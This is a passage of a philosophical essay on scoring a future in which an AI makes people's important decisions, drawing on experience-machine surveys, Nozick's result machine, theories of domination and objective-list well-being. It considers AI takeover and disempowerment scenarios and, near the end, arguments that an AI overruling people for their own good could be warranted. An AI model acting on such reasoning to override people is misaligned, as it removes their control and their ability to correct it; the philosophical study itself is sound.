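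These figures imply that roughly 29 of the 66 refusals rested on a misreading. Removing them leaves about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, so 74 per cent of the remaining respondents still refuse. If all 29 would have accepted after reading the story properly, refusals would fall to 47 per cent of the full sample. Imaginative resistance alone could account for at most about a third of the refusals, and status quo bias probably influenced some of the same people, so the two shares can't be added together.

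Whether 74 per cent is enough depends on what the argument means by a "vast majority" of reasonable people. In *Deconstructive Replication*, Weijers and Unger (2017) tentatively suggest a threshold of 70 per cent for raw results and 80 per cent after researchers remove unsuitable answers. Nozick's scenario meets only the raw threshold. Weijers and Unger also report that at least 39 per cent of answers to Nozick's scenario were unsuitable, compared with at least 23 per cent for Weijers's cleaner version, which asks about oneself.

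The correction is uncertain because people don't always know why they made a choice, and because the calculation above removes faulty refusals without checking for faulty acceptances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects to counting "the machine seems scary or unnatural" as overactive imagination, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

### Whether philosophers judge better

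Defenders of Nozick can reply that students' reactions matter less than those of people who have spent years thinking about value. Geist (2024), in *Is the Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, separates two versions of this expertise objection. The first is that philosophers might have a better intuitive grasp of what is valuable, and the second is that they might be better at ignoring irrelevant details.

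In 2018 the philosopher Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers are better than laypeople at ignoring irrelevant details, by giving both groups several versions of the experience machine. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople gave reasons that showed imaginative resistance or overactive imagination. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the question concerned only the person's own good.

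This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that training protects philosophers from these mistakes. It doesn't directly test whether philosophers have a better grasp of value, and it's hard to see how anyone could test that without first agreeing on what is valuable. Philosophers also learn from textbooks that one should refuse the machine, so their agreement may partly reflect their education. The 77 per cent in the PhilPeople survey therefore adds little to the students' 84 per cent. That survey also asked only whether respondents would enter, not whether they thought entering would be bad for them.

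### Replacing the machine with a pill

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven published another variation in 2018. 29 per cent of people accepted the machine when given a short description of it, while 53 per cent accepted a pill that provided the pleasant experiences instead. One explanation is that people find pills familiar and find tanks and electrodes disturbing. If so, part of the usual refusal doesn't come from valuing contact with reality.

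The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pill raises a different question from the machine. The pill makes people feel better but leaves their perception of the world intact, so they can still see their real friends and do their real jobs. They give up having feelings that suit their circumstances. This objection is right about the comparison, because the pill changes both the technology and the contact with reality, and nobody can tell which change produced the extra 24 points. Someone who cares deeply about reality could consistently refuse the machine and take the pill.

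The pill result is still awkward for hedonists, because 47 per cent refused a happier life that didn't require leaving the real world. Some may have worried about side effects or addiction, as people do with real drugs. Others may think that feelings should fit the facts, which would be a reason to reject hedonism even without the experience machine.

### Later studies and other populations

Most of these participants were students or online workers in English-speaking countries. Inglis ran a study at a Chinese university, published in 2021, but she also changed the scenario. Her machine gives every sentient being a constant high like that of heroin, with no simulated world. When she asked, "is this a good future that we should desire to achieve?", only 5.3 per cent said yes.

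Because the country and the scenario changed together, we can't tell from the result whether Chinese students react differently to Nozick's machine. Her question is closer to the task of scoring a future than a question about one person's choice is. But people can call a future bad for moral reasons, or because a constant high sounds boring or disgusting, without thinking that its inhabitants have low well-being.

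Familiarity with virtual reality might also change people's answers. In the first of Weijers's two Mechanical Turk surveys, people more interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept the machine. But he had tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, which he called "fishing", and interest in virtual reality did not predict answers in the second survey. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes much of the reluctance to status quo bias and risk aversion, and discusses people who find meaning in the virtual world *Second Life*. Their experience is relevant to simulated lives, but unlike people in Nozick's machine, they know where they are and share that world with real people.

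### Using the results to score a future

The argument from people's choices deserves less confidence than it used to get. Its claim that a vast majority would refuse the machine holds for Nozick's original wording, but not for Boris or for people whose families have already left. The Monaco result and the survey about families also support other explanations for why people refuse. The prison result weakens the argument only a little, and the pill result is too ambiguous to weaken it much.

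None of this undermines the comparison between two lives that feel the same, because a survey in which the machine offers more pleasure can't show that reality is worth nothing. Cosker-Rowland's survey tests a similar comparison directly and supports it, although the caveat about the missing answer still applies.

These percentages can't be converted into a control loss. They count how many people made each choice, and a choice shows only whether someone values reality more or less than the pleasure at stake. The 45 per cent who chose reality for Boris thought it was worth more than the lost pleasure, but we don't know how much more, and Weijers didn't specify the amount of pleasure in a unit an economist could use.

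The surveys also don't isolate control. Entering the machine takes away real friends and achievements and knowledge of one's situation, as well as the power to affect the world, so people could refuse because of any of these losses. The closest thing to a test is a change in Weijers's wording. In 2011 he told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 75 out of 124 (60 per cent) chose it for Boris. In the later version it only "felt like" they did, and 54.5 per cent chose it. A six-point difference between different groups of students is well within sampling error. Even a larger difference would concern only Boris's decisions about his own life, because neither version mentions who governs the world outside.

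## Moving from lost reality to lost control

The people in the test case are awake, their friends are real, and they know that an AI makes every important decision. They also still have characters, since someone who lives in comfort can be kind or cowardly. If the experience machine is bad because its users lose touch with the world, that objection doesn't apply to the test case. Anyone who still finds these lives lacking has to say what else is missing.

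### The result machine

Nozick's result machine is a closer match to advanced AI than his experience machine. It produces in the world any result you would have produced, and in a joint project it contributes your share of the effort. If you would have found a cure, the cure exists and real patients recover. Nozick described the device in a single sentence, but he found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines.

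A University of Notre Dame teaching page on Nozick describes an example using all three machines. The transformation machine turns you into a talented doctor, the result machine produces a cure for the common cold, and the experience machine lets you feel that you discovered it through your own research. The page asks whether you would value this as much as training to be a doctor and finding the cure yourself. The example is a flawed test of control because the doctor has a false belief about her own career, so readers who prefer the real career may only be objecting to the delusion. Without the experience machine, she would know that a machine found the cure, and her situation would be much more like that of someone whose AI delivers results.

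Something similar already happens on a small scale. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve a tool-assisted speedrun of the video game Pokémon Blue, a playthrough planned with software to be as fast as possible. The friend had never speedrun the game, but after a couple of days of prompts he had a world record. The record is real and he knows how he got it. But he chose the game and the goal, and he could have stopped whenever he liked.

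Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, would call this indirect control. A driver controls a car directly by turning the wheel, while a passenger controls it indirectly by instructing a willing chauffeur. Nyholm also lists several aspects of control: whether a thing follows your wishes, and whether you understand it, can monitor it, can intervene, and can change or stop it. A person can have some of these without the others. In the test case, the AI may follow people's wishes very closely, and people may be able to watch what it does, but they can't intervene or stop it.

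The result machine produces what you would have produced, so a different person would get different results. In the test case, an AI makes all the decisions, and the results don't depend in this way on what anyone would have produced. If people lose something by using the result machine, they probably lose at least as much in the test case, although they may get better results in return.

### Two lives with the same goods

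We can adapt Crisp's comparison of two lives so that they differ mainly in control. Ines and Marta both leave a law firm at 30, move to a fishing town and spend the rest of their lives building wooden boats. They are equally skilled, have equally close friends and enjoy their days equally. Ines chose this life, and if she had chosen differently she would have lived differently. An AI chose it for Marta. The AI correctly judged that she would have chosen this life herself, but it would have steered her there whatever she said. Marta knows this and doesn't mind.

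Each woman knows how her life came about, so the two can't share all their beliefs, but neither believes anything false. Marta's boats are as much her own work as Ines's are, so a lack of achievement can't explain much of the difference. Both lives benefit other people equally, which removes most of the moral reasons for preferring one.

Ines's life still seems better for her than Marta's is for Marta, because only Ines directed her own life. This judgement is less secure than the one about Molly and Polly. None of the surveys on the experience machine asked about a case like this, and plenty of people have lived well in trades and marriages that their parents chose. Where parents normally make these choices, people may not think Marta has lost anything.

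The comparison also has the freebie problem, because Ines has everything that Marta has and control as well. One remedy is to let the AI choose better than Marta would have, which is the usual argument for letting it choose at all. Suppose it finds her a town that suits her better, and she ends up a little happier than Ines. Anyone who then thinks the two lives are equally good values the control Marta lacks as much as her extra happiness. If that happiness is worth half a unit of flow utility, so is the control.

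A third boatbuilder, Nora, helps show what that price is for. She chose her life as Ines did. She didn't know then that an AI would have steered her into the same life if she had chosen anything else. The AI never had to act, and she wasn't upset when she learned about it later.

| | Chose her life herself | Would have lived differently if she had chosen differently |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | yes |
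| Nora | yes | no |
| Marta | no | no |

Nozick remarked that the wish to live one's own life connects with questions about free will, and Nora's case raises one of them. Her choice made no difference to how she lived, but she weighed her options and acted on her own decision, and she doesn't seem to have lost much. If she didn't, most of the value lies in choosing and acting, and an AI could preserve a lot of it by intervening only when people choose something it wouldn't have chosen.

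That arrangement works less well for a whole population. Nora was lucky that her choice agreed with the AI's. Among billions of people, many would choose differently, and the AI would override them, leaving them in Marta's position, or a worse one if they minded. Even those who agreed with the AI would know that their decisions stood only because they agreed.

### Individual and collective control

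The AI didn't need to rule the world to take away Marta's individual control, and a domineering family could have done the same. People can also lose collective control while keeping individual control, so it helps to distinguish the ways AI could disempower people.

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over someone, incapacitation is the loss of a person's capacity to build a flourishing life, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. The test case involves disenfranchisement by definition. It involves little incapacitation if food, shelter and company are enough for a flourishing life, but a good deal if people must also build that life for themselves.

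Bales also points out that one party can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients can also do more. People in the test case may therefore be able to do many things nobody can do today, such as staying healthy for two centuries, even though they decide less.

Collective control could matter separately from control over one's own life. In one scenario, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity then has no say in the broadest course of civilisation. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment. These people still direct their own lives and govern their planet, and their lives don't seem much worse for having no say over the rest of the galaxy. If that is right, collective control matters to individuals mainly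 where it affects the society they live in.

On Bales's definition, humanity keeps its influence even if a single human dictator decides everything. But if an AI replaced that dictator and ruled in the same way, the billions of people being ruled would have about as much control as before, so it can't matter much to them that the ruler is human. Anyone who thinks that people lose something when AI takes over from a democracy must therefore value a share in governing, or protection from bad government.

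People could lose both kinds of control without anyone seizing power. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more. A government funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens' work and has less reason to listen to them, though elections might continue. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who similarly fears that within 5 to 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science. Even if nobody deceived them, they wouldn't know how to use their votes. A score for such a future would need to subtract a loss of control that grows each year, because no takeover date marks when the loss begins.

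In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much control to hand over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Castro, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency, and he distinguished an AI that governs from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for preserving individual agency and humanity's control over its future.

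Amodei's distinction is useful for scoring because an AI that designs a drug on request is like a result machine with an off switch, while an AI that governs also takes collective control. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values through moral reflection. Someone could accept this because the AIs would decide better, and still think that people lose something by no longer deciding for themselves.

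### Living under a kind master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would still have something to complain about even if an AI looked after them perfectly. He begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks we would still be pets even if our owners were kind, and he uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom to explain why.

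According to Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A party with this power dominates even if it is benevolent and never interferes. The AI in Growiec and Prettner's cornucopia keeps improving its picture of human welfare, so it does follow people's interests, but people can't make it do so.

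Power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify what they do in terms citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop them if the justification fails, by overthrowing them as a last resort. Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI might carry out what people decide after a public discussion. He grants that this reply has some merit, but a superintelligent AI could defeat any attempt to restrain it, so people would still depend on its willingness to listen.

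The same problem arises even if the AI never wants to harm anyone. People would be free only if it could not act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be risky, because its idea of people's interests might come to differ from theirs.

Sparrow's argument is about freedom. He calls such a future dystopian but doesn't claim that every life in it has lower well-being, which is the question that matters for a consumption-based score. Part of the answer is psychological. People at the mercy of someone powerful try to guess what he wants and find it hard to make plans, as Sparrow says many women and employees will recognise. Fear and uncertainty lower well-being on most theories, but after a few generations of reliable comfort, people in the test case might feel neither.

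Lack of freedom could also be bad for people in itself. Nyholm notes that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum counts control over one's environment, including political participation, among the capabilities that are good as ends. Whether this kind of autonomy belongs on the list is a question for objective-list theories. Even if it does, "domination" may not be the right word for its absence.

Suppose two men lead equally contented lives, but one has a neighbour who could ruin him with impunity and is too decent to do it. On Pettit's definition, the neighbour dominates him. It is easy to believe that nobody should have such power, but much harder to believe that it makes the man's life go badly. An earthquake could ruin him too, but nobody would say that it dominates him. Domination seems mainly to concern how one agent stands towards another, and so to be more a wrong than a loss of well-being.

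In the test case, though, the AI uses its power all the time. It does to everyone what it did to Marta, and the control loss d already includes that, so adding a further amount for domination would risk counting the same loss twice. The wrong of placing humanity under a master can still count against the future as a whole, but it would need a separate term. The control loss is subtracted from every year of every life, so the total doubles if people live twice as long, and there is no obvious reason why the wrong should double too.

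Losing control might not wrong people who consented to it. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this and benefit from it, so the coach doesn't disempower them. If people voted to hand over power, the AI might be like the coach. But unlike players, who can usually leave a team, people in the test case can't reverse the handover, and later generations never got to vote on it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks how most of humanity would get to consent at all.

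### How much one person has to lose

Hardly anyone today has a measurable say over humanity's course. An equal share among more than eight billion people would be less than one part in eight billion, and most people have less than that because a few governments and companies make the largest decisions. Humanity as a whole may not have much control either. The LessWrong essay *human empowerment in an ai society* mentions arms races, which can leave every nation in a situation none of them wanted. If people have so little control now, losing it can hardly make their lives much worse.

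This is a strong objection to counting collective control, but it doesn't affect individual control. One person has almost no influence over the course of civilisation but a great deal over whom she marries, where she lives and what she does all day. These decisions are consequential for her, so in the test case the AI makes them. Most of d therefore has to come from individual control, and a future where AI ran governments but left people's private lives alone would have a much smaller control loss.

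Even individual control is unevenly spread today. Someone who works long hours under a harsh boss, or whose family decides whom she marries, has less of it to lose. Wealth might free her from the people who control her now. Nyholm considers control over other people usually bad in itself, so ending their control over her would be a gain. Jones fitted his constant of 7 to Americans, so a loss of control estimated from American lives could be too large for much of the world.

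Supporters of collective control can reply that the objection mistakenly divides this control into individual shares. A singer in a choir of 100 doesn't get a hundredth of the value of singing in a concert, and someone who joins a successful campaign takes part in all of it, even if it would have succeeded without her. Nozick's result machine would make her contribution for her. If she would rather make it herself, she cares about contributing as well as about the result.

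This is a reasonable answer for people who take part in politics or large public projects. It applies less to the many who don't. People in the test case could also still sing in choirs. The answer justifies adding something to d for collective control, but probably not much for the average person. Someone who strongly wants humanity to govern itself may lose more, if satisfying such desires is part of well-being.

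Collective control also protects people, and each person's protection doesn't shrink as the population grows. A single voter can't remove a bad government, but everyone in the country is safer because voters can remove one together. When humanity loses the power to contest and reverse decisions, each person loses all of this protection, which may be the best reason not to hand over power irreversibly.

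It is a weaker reason to give the test case a lower score. The protection is valuable because things might go wrong, and in the test case people stay rich and healthy, so they never need it. An economist deciding whether to allow a real handover should include the danger, since nobody could know beforehand that the handover would turn out so well. But the danger belongs in the probability of a worse outcome, which Growiec and Prettner's hazard rate can already represent. Including it in d as well would count it twice.

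## Choosing and applying an objective list

Marta doesn't mind that an AI chose her life for her, but an objective-list theorist can still say she has lost something. If the list includes control over one's own life, the control loss d is above zero even for people who are perfectly content. A scorer who uses the theory therefore has to decide what goes on the list.

### What the theory denies

Some philosophers believe that nothing can be good for a person unless she has a favourable attitude towards it, such as wanting or enjoying it. Objective-list theorists reject this. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) points out that this view is easy to confuse with a claim they can accept, that whether a person has a certain good may depend on her attitudes. For example, nobody has a friend without feeling some affection for him. But someone could have a friend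 and see no value in friendship, and on an objective-list theory the friendship would still be good for her.

Fletcher argues that hedonists are in the same position. If an ascetic avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul and feels some anyway, hedonists have to say it was good for him. Fletcher therefore classes hedonism as an objective list with one item. Hedonism and the longer lists are claims about which things benefit people, while desire theory is a claim about what makes them beneficial. He compares this to the difference between the Ten Commandments and the theory that God's commands make actions wrong.

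The philosopher Richard Arneson used an invented poet called Samantha to defend the view that something can make a person's life better even if she doesn't value it. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) retells her story. Samantha has written an excellent poem but thinks it worthless, because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly aesthetic theory. In a second version, she also loves someone who loves her back, but her Stoic philosophy tells her that attachments make a life worse, so she neither wants nor approves of the relationship. Other things keep her fairly cheerful. Arneson thinks that the poem and the love make her life better anyway. In *The Desirability of the Good*, Reichlin (2025) doubts that the second version is possible, since someone who in no way endorses a loving relationship can't really be said to love, though this objection is harder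 to apply to the poem.

### What philosophers put on the list

Derek Parfit gave the theory its name in 1984. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, he suggests that the good things might include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. He also lists bad things, including being deceived, being manipulated and "being deprived of liberty or dignity".

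The legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion (*The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights*, 2020). He meant them as the starting points of all practical reasoning, and so of morality as well as well-being. A later version by Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle replaces "play" with "skilled work and play" (NLNRAC, *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*).

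James Griffin's encyclopedia entry *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’* (1998) lists happiness, knowledge, accomplishment, personal relations "and so on". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Griffin's 1986 book for the idea that autonomy also belongs on the list. Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* and Rice's *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) give almost identical lists of five goods. Reichlin and Fletcher each list six, with Reichlin including aesthetic experience and health, and Fletcher including happiness, self-respect and virtue.

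| | Autonomy | Achievement | Knowledge | Friendship | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | loss of liberty is a bad | developing one's abilities | yes | parenthood only | no |
| Finnis | practical reasonableness | skilled work, in the later list | yes | yes | no |
| Griffin | yes | yes | yes | yes | happiness |
| Hooker | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rice | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
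| Fletcher | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Reichlin | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Fletcher's list omits autonomy, so a scorer who applies it as published would rate Ines and Marta about equally well off. A scorer using Hooker's list would rate Ines better off. Whether losing control lowers a person's score therefore depends on which list the scorer uses.

Fletcher and Hooker don't disagree about autonomy, however. Fletcher leaves it out because he had no space to test it, and he mentions freedom, love and aesthetic appreciation as other candidates he didn't get to. He leaves out knowledge, by contrast, because it seems good for people only where it is an achievement or an exercise of intellectual virtue, and he already counts both. *The Objective Value of Appreciating Beauty and Living Morally*, a reply to Hooker, accepts all five of his goods, including autonomy, and argues only that he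 should have added two more. Still, these writers read one another and live in similar societies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of lists suggests.

### Testing autonomy for a place

Hooker tests a candidate good by imagining two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of that good. If the extra amount doesn't make the life better for the person living it, the candidate fails. If it does, one still has to check whether the improvement comes from other goods that the candidate brought with it.

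Hooker says that a life contains autonomy to the extent that the person has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her own value judgements, and she has considered those judgements at least once. He finds the life with more autonomy better. A rival explanation is that people who run their own lives end up with more pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement. Hooker replies that autonomy also leads to missed pleasures, ruined friendships and failed projects. We can imagine two lives that are equal in all these respects and differ only in autonomy.

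Whether autonomy is valuable only as a means matters more in the test case than in ordinary life. People often defend letting adults choose for themselves by saying that adults know their own tastes and circumstances best. If that were autonomy's only value, people would lose nothing by handing their choices to an AI that knew those things better than they did.

Hooker shows that the comparison is possible, but readers may struggle to keep other considerations out of it. For most of history, people without control over their lives were at somebody's mercy and often suffered for it. A reader can accept that Marta is as happy as Ines and still be reacting to that pattern. Fletcher recommends checking for this kind of distraction. A partial check is the version in which Marta ends up happier than Ines. Anyone who still thinks Ines has something Marta lacks can't be thinking only of control's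 usefulness. Hooker's own comparison also has the freebie problem, so it can't show how much autonomy is worth.

Fletcher also recommends asking whether something already on the list covers the candidate. Perhaps what Ines has is just another achievement, finding a good life for herself. Hooker rejects a similar suggestion, that friendship is only a kind of achievement. He assumes that the more of a good a life already contains, the less each addition of it adds. If the suggestion were right, someone with many achievements and no friends would gain little from her first friend, but in fact she would gain hugely.

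The same argument supports treating autonomy as separate from achievement. Imagine a violinist whose parents chose her instrument, her teachers, her husband and her tours, and who has had one triumph after another. At 40 she decides something important for herself for the first time. If autonomy were a kind of achievement, this decision would add very little to a life already so successful. It seems to add a lot, although some of that may be her relief at escaping her parents, which makes the example less clear-cut than Hooker's.

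Hooker devised another test to find out whether living morally is good for the person who does it. He asks whether we feel sorry for people who lack a good. We do if they lack pleasure, friendship, autonomy, achievement or knowledge, unless they have more of the other goods to make up for it. But we don't feel sorry for people because they fail to live morally, so he tentatively leaves moral goodness off his list.

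The "unless" matters in the test case because people there have wealth and health, and may live twice as long. Few of us feel sorry for the heir to a throne, even though other people chose his job before he was born. Perhaps his wealth makes up for the lack of choice, or perhaps envy keeps us from sympathizing. Hooker warns that a lack of sympathy is weaker evidence than its presence, since something may be blocking it.

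### Which autonomy the AI takes away

How much autonomy people lose also depends on how the scorer defines autonomy. Arneson defines it as pursuing and achieving goals one has adopted for oneself after reflection. For the philosopher Joseph Raz, it requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence. If Marta thought about boatbuilding after the AI had steered her into it and adopted it as her own goal, she would have a good deal of autonomy in Arneson's sense but little in Raz's or Hooker's, because no other life was open to her.

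Nora is a harder case for Hooker. She chose boatbuilding without knowing that the AI would have overruled any other choice. Strictly speaking, she had no options either, but she doesn't seem to have lost much, which suggests that his definition is too demanding. Arneson's definition may be too easy to satisfy, since a prisoner could meet it by sincerely embracing the goals he can still pursue in prison.

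All these definitions concern individual control, so including autonomy on the list does not justify subtracting anything for a lack of collective control. Reichlin comes closest to including collective control. He treats autonomy and freedom as one good, and his examples include expressing political opinions and the depressing effects of losing a democracy, but these are mostly things that individuals do or suffer.

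### What survives in the test case

By definition, d covers only goods that disappear along with control. An AI that outperforms people at everything would change their lives even if they could still overrule it, so the right comparison for a future without control is an equally rich and automated future that people govern themselves.

| Good | In the test case | In the self-governed future |
|---|---|---|
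| Friendship | survives | survives |
| Pleasure | survives and may grow | survives and may grow |
| Knowledge | mostly survives | mostly survives |
| Achievement | shrinks, and large public projects go | shrinks |
| Autonomy | survives only in small matters | survives |

Friendship is the easiest item on the list to score. Hooker describes a woman called Frieda who has forgiven her moody and sometimes self-destructive friend Markus and stayed interested in him for decades. No AI can do this for her. An AI that decides where people live will also influence whom they meet, but Hooker argues that even a relationship someone neither chose nor welcomed can become one of the best things in her life.

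People in the test case are not deceived, and an AI could teach them very well. Hooker ranks explanatory knowledge above trivia, and knowledge of important facts about oneself above knowledge of general truths about physics. People can have the knowledge he ranks higher without discovering it themselves. They would do less well on Fletcher's view, because someone who is told the answer has achieved little. The AI's reasons may also be too complicated for anyone to follow, but that could happen in the self-governed future as well.

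A comfortable life without control offers less achievement, though perhaps the loss is smaller than one would expect. Hooker follows Thomas Hurka in ranking long and difficult achievements above short and easy ones, and running a marathon remains long and difficult even though cars exist. Reichlin's standard is lower, since he accepts stamp collecting as an achievement, though not counting blades of grass. Perfectionists will ask whether such pastimes exercise human capacities as fully as necessary work does. The achievements that clearly disappear are those that depend on being first or being needed, such as finding a cure for a disease that has none.

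But an AI that designs drugs on request takes away that achievement as much as an AI that governs does, so the loss appears in both columns and doesn't belong in d. Losing control itself takes away only achievements that consist in making large decisions, such as ending a war or reforming a legal system. Few people achieve anything like that today, so the average loss is probably small.

Applying a list also requires separating goods that become unavailable from goods that people stop pursuing. People can't discover a cure that already exists. They can still learn the violin, but might not bother if an AI plays it better. On an objective-list theory they go without the good either way, because the benefit comes from achieving something, not from having the chance to. The first loss follows from the description of the future, but the second is a prediction about how people will behave. That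 prediction could easily be wrong, since people kept playing chess after computers overtook them. And if people give up the violin because comfort makes them lazy, they would do so in the self-governed future too, so the loss belongs in d only if having no say discourages them.

Autonomy is different, because on Hooker's definition having the options is part of the good. Someone who has never thought of leaving her home town still has the option today, but in the test case she would lose it and could not get it back by her own effort.

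Among the goods that only some lists include, health improves, and beauty, play and religion remain. People lose hardly anything on Finnis's list, except perhaps some practical reasonableness, and they can still reason carefully about small matters. Self-respect, which is on Fletcher's list, is less certain to survive. If a lifetime of being looked after wears it down, people lose something even on his list, so leaving out autonomy reduces d, but not necessarily to zero.

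### The charge that lists are arbitrary

Critics ask why these items are on the list rather than others. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, complains that the theory fails to explain what its goods have in common. Fletcher replies that all explanations stop somewhere. If you ask a hedonist why pleasure is good for people, or a desire theorist why it is good for people to get what they want, neither can say anything much more informative than that it is.

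This is a fair defence of the theory as a whole, but it doesn't help a scorer who has two lists and needs to know whether autonomy is on the right one. Reichlin tries to provide a criterion. He proposes that the goods on the list are desirable, and that something is desirable if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who get it are glad of it, even if they didn't want it before.
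3. The satisfaction lasts.
4. People who have it without noticing can come to appreciate what it does for them.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it, even if they never particularly enjoyed it.

Reichlin takes people's desires as evidence that these things are good, not as what makes them good. For example, the fact that most people are glad of friendship is evidence that it is good for them. Pleasure may fail the third condition. He argues that autonomy meets all five and relies especially on the fifth, citing how losing independence in old age reduces well-being.

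That evidence is weaker than it looks. Old people who lose their independence are often also ill, in pain or lonely, and people whose democracy collapses have good reason to be afraid. Status quo bias could also explain why people miss what they have lost. To show that autonomy passes, one would need to find people who lost only control over their lives and still missed it long after the shock wore off.

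The first condition has a further problem in the test case, because Reichlin doesn't specify who counts as "most people". After a few generations without control, most people alive might neither want it nor miss it. If they are the ones who count, an AI could take autonomy off the list by raising people who don't want it. Reichlin can reply that desirability, as he understands it, rests on basic features of human nature, which a change in upbringing doesn't alter. But then human nature determines what belongs on the list, and the five conditions are only a way of finding out about human nature.

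### The charge that lists alienate people from their own good

The philosopher Peter Railton wrote that a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to engage the person at all. If Marta is happy and does not want to run her own life, it seems presumptuous to tell her she is missing something.

Fletcher replies that every good on his list includes some favourable attitude. Achieving something involves having aimed at it, and friendship involves affection, so nobody can do well on his list while being indifferent to everything in her life. Reichlin thinks this misses the point, because someone can care about her friend's happiness without ever having wanted a friendship. He replies instead that most people come to value the listed goods once they have experienced them. He accepts that a few never will, and that autonomy may be worth less to people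 who suffer from having to make decisions.

Parfit's essay ends with a compromise view that the best thing for people is to have the goods and want them, and that neither has much value without the other. A scorer who adopts this view would subtract little or nothing for people in the test case who don't care about control, and a good deal for those who do. Ronald Dworkin similarly holds that other people's love doesn't improve a misanthrope's life if he thinks it is worthless.

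Both views are hard to apply here because the arrangement being evaluated may have produced the contentment. Arneson once held that welfare was the satisfaction of preferences. He gave this up partly because people in terrible situations learn to want very little, so a slave with modest wishes could count as doing well. He tried to repair the theory by asking what people would want after calm and informed reflection, but concluded that oppression might damage some people so badly that they would still endorse their narrow desires.

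People in the test case aren't slaves, and many may have thought carefully about living under an AI and decided that it suits them. But the fact that they don't mind is poor evidence that they have lost nothing. Objective-list theorists can accept more easily than their rivals that people may lose something without minding.

Dropping lists altogether wouldn't necessarily help either. Raibley prefers a theory on which people benefit when they knowingly bring about, through their own activity, things they deeply value. Someone who cares about curing diseases would gain nothing in this way from an AI that cured them all without her help.

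### The charge that lists invite paternalism

If people can be wrong about what is good for them, someone who knows better might be justified in overruling them. Arneson accepted this. He held that a person's wanting or enjoying a thing is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for it to benefit her. He also defended hard paternalism in principle, which means overriding even a fully voluntary choice for the person's own good. His example is Tom, a healthy young man who is sulking over a trivial disappointment and decides to kill himself, although he knows he would soon get over it.

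Arneson also argued from fairness. How well people choose depends largely on their genes and upbringing, and bad choosers tend to end up worse off. He suspected that opposition to paternalism was "an ideology of the good choosers", since bad choosers gain most from paternalistic rules.

The argument supports much more paternalism when the paternalist is an AI that decides everything better than we do, because we are all bad choosers by comparison. Arneson gave three reasons for restraint in practice, and two of them are much weaker against an AI. One is that laws can't take account of each person's circumstances, but an AI could tailor its decisions to everyone individually. Another is that singling out bad choosers humiliates them, but an AI that overruled the whole population would single out nobody. The third reason still applies, because autonomy is itself on the list, so people lose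 something when they are overruled, and sometimes they lose more than they gain. How far an AI should go in running people's lives for their own good would then depend almost entirely on how much autonomy is worth.

*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* argues that Arneson can't consistently appeal to autonomy here. He defines autonomy as involving a person's reflective approval of her own goals, so giving it weight brings back the attitudes he had excluded. This objection seems overstated, because a good can have attitudes among its ingredients without being good only for people who value it, as Fletcher's distinction shows. Arneson can consistently say that autonomy benefits someone who thinks it is worthless, just as the poem benefits Samantha.

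*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* proposes a revision that is more useful for the test case. A listed good would benefit a person unless she rejected it after sincere and informed reflection, free of prejudice and of the habit of wanting only what she can get. A nun who takes a vow of obedience after years of thought might reject control over her life in this way. If so, d would be zero for her, but not for someone who had never learned to want control. After several generations it would be hard to tell these two kinds of people apart, especially if the AI had also brought them up.

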